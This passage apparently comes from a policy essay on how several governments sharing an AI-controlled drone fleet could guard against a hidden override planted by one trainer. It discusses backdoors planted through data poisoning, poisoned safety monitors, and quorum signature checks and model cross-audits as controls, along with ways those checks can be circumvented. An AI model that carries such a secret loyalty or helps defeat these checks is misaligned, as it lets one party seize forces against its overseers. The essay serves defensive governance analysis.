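A would then have to get its override past four suspicious partners before training started. But all five would still end up with the same model, and every copy would contain anything the partners missed. Even if all five governments approved the model honestly, an intelligence service could have put an override in it by recruiting one of the data inspectors or by planting text on public websites years earlier.

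Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed central project could reduce the risk of a coup compared with the present, when very little constrains AI companies. He thinks several regulated projects would probably reduce it further. Joint training also doesn't stop the government that hosts the machines from sending in soldiers to seize the finished model. If the five governments must agree on every change to the data, they might never finish training the model.

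### A check outside the model

The partners could instead accept that the model might have an override, and make sure that its decision alone can't carry out any order that the treaty lists as always needing a quorum. Each drone could carry a small program that holds the five governments' public keys and ignores any such order unless three valid signatures cover that exact order, including the time and target. The model could still plan operations and draft orders. But if A sent its password, the model would produce an unsigned order, and the drone would ignore it.

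This is probably the best single protection against a hidden override, because each government could read the whole program, compile it separately, and compare the results.

An override could still affect whatever the program doesn't cover. If moving up to ten drones needs no signatures, A could have the model move ten drones four times, so the limits should apply to a week's movements rather than to each order. A more serious problem is that the governments would sign orders based largely on the model's reports. A triggered model might describe a strike on a partner's ally as the interception of smugglers, and get three signatures from officials who believed it. Officials would need some information from outside the model.

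Having another AI judge which orders need signatures would be risky. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the monitor too. It cites work by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens a model's inputs and outputs, with so little loss of robustness that red-teaming could miss it. If the check has to include an AI, neither A nor any company that supplied A should train it.

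A government that physically holds the drones can also replace the program. It would have to do this drone by drone, which takes time and might attract attention, whereas a password works at once. The partners could slow this further by storing the drones in one another's territory, though each would then worry about the government hosting its drones.

A check that works can also cause deadlock. If a missile attack cuts off three governments, the other two can't produce the third signature, and the drones stay on the ground. A's defence ministry might have wanted a private override for this situation. The partners could reduce that temptation by agreeing on an open emergency rule, for example that any two governments may use the drones defensively over their own territory.

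### Separately trained AIs that have to agree

Banerjee's point about different developers is useful if the partners have models from different trainers. A principal who has corrupted one developer's model has probably not corrupted the others, so a second model may flag strange behavior by the first. Five copies of A's model don't provide this check, because they all contain the same override.

Davidson described a version of this on the AXRP podcast. Two companies train their models separately, and each model audits the other for secret loyalties. The military then installs both, so that one model controls a robot and the other can shut it down. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors.

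Each of the five governments could train its own model or hire a different company to do it. A drone would accept a consequential order only if at least three of the models independently confirmed that the order had a quorum. If two were enough, governments A and B could each plant an override, secretly agree to use them together, and get past a rule that requires three governments.

With three, A would have to corrupt two models besides its own. That would be difficult if the models really were separate, but several governments could easily start from the same open-weight model, train on the same public text, or have the same AI write their training examples. Since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor, one set of poisoned web pages could in principle reach all five models. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator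 put text in public code repositories that later allowed users to bypass the guardrails of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so their report isn't independent confirmation, and the case involves an outsider's jailbreak rather than a trainer's override. But the same text was available to every other developer that collected public code.

A small chance that several models share a compromised source can account for most of the risk that they all obey the same password. Continuing the illustration, suppose each of three models independently has a 3.2% chance of obeying A's password. The chance that all three obey it is then about 3 in 100,000. Adding a 1% chance that a common source planted the same override in all of them raises the total to slightly over 1%, about 300 times as high. The partners would therefore gain more from tracing where each model's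 data came from than from adding a fourth model.

Requiring agreement also means that a trainer could plant a hidden veto in one model and use it to ground the drones during an attack. Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar case, in which a drone works normally until it sees a particular visual marker and then fails to engage the target. Davidson's two-model design is vulnerable because either trainer could plant such a veto. If any three of five models can approve an order, one trainer's veto isn't enough to block it.

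The same rule helps with honest mistakes. If each of five models independently rejects 5% of properly approved orders by mistake, requiring all five to agree would block about 23% of those orders, while requiring any three would block about 0.1%. The models would tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so the actual rate with three would be higher than 0.1%.

There may not be five suitable models to choose from. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead of the rest. The weaker models might then approve plans they didn't fully understand, and although they could still count signatures, a short program does that better.

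### When one party has the hardware

None of these designs works for long against a government that controls the machines. As Davidson told AXRP, if a government owns the military robots and installs software loyal to itself, nobody else can install their own AI on them. Government A could disconnect the other governments' models from its fifth of the fleet and run its own version instead.

He also points out that a coup doesn't need most of the forces. If 10% of military AI systems secretly obey one person and the other 90% respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing, the 10% may be enough. A quorum-trained AI is built to do nothing when in doubt. Suppose A seizes its own drones and cuts communications with two of its partners. The remaining two can't reach a quorum of three, so their drones stay idle while A's fly.

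The partners could require fewer governments to agree to stop drones than to use them. Any two governments might be allowed to ground the whole fleet, or to send their own drones against any that were flying without approval. But two governments could then also disable a fleet that the other three legitimately needed. The choice depends on whether the partners fear each other more than an outside enemy, and they may disagree about that.

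### The risk of exposure years later

Even if B can't find an override today, A has to consider what B might find in five years. Davidson told AXRP that somebody might invent a better test, run it on a company's stored weights, and expose the company for having a secretly loyal model long after that model had gone out of use. The company would therefore want to lock the weights away and delete the training records. He suggests that for much of the period in which AI is improving quickly, a would-be plotter might keep concluding that it could get caught.

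Joint control strengthens this deterrent because each of the other governments has a copy of the weights, so A can't withhold them. Those governments should keep every version, along with whatever training data and logs they can get, and announce that they will retest the versions whenever detection methods improve.

A simple model shows when this would work. Let *G* be what A expects to gain from having the override, *L* what it would lose if its partners found out, and *e* the chance that they find out before A uses it. The threat of exposure deters A if

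*e* × *L* > *G*.

If A has a 20% chance of being exposed over ten years, the loss has to be more than five times the gain to deter it. That seems achievable if A wants the override only as insurance against a deadlock. The risks Banerjee and Aarne list include diplomatic damage, sanctions and retaliation for a state caught tampering with AI, and prosecution for an insider. A treaty could also permanently strip A of its role as trainer and make it forfeit a large deposit held by a neutral country.

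Deterrence is much weaker if A plans to use the override soon. If the chance of exposure in the first year is 2%, the loss from exposure would have to be fifty times the gain to deter A. And if the first use leaves A in command of the region, later exposure does it little harm, because nobody can impose the penalty. Late discovery doesn't repair the damage either. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, the company finds the backdoor nine months after the attackers begin exploiting it, and the victims have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which parts are safe.

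A could also claim that the exception was an accident, as xAI did with some plausibility when Grok looked up its owner's opinions. The treaty could avoid that argument by making A give up the training role for any exception that favours it, whatever the cause, and reserving heavier penalties for cases where intent is proved. If the penalties for an honest mistake were too severe, no government would agree to train the model.

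Once someone had the trigger, they could at least prove easily that an override exists. The partners could load a stored copy of the model, check its fingerprint against the one they all signed, and enter the password on a machine with no drones attached. If the model acted without three approvals, everyone present would see it, and A couldn't say that its accuser had tampered with the weights.
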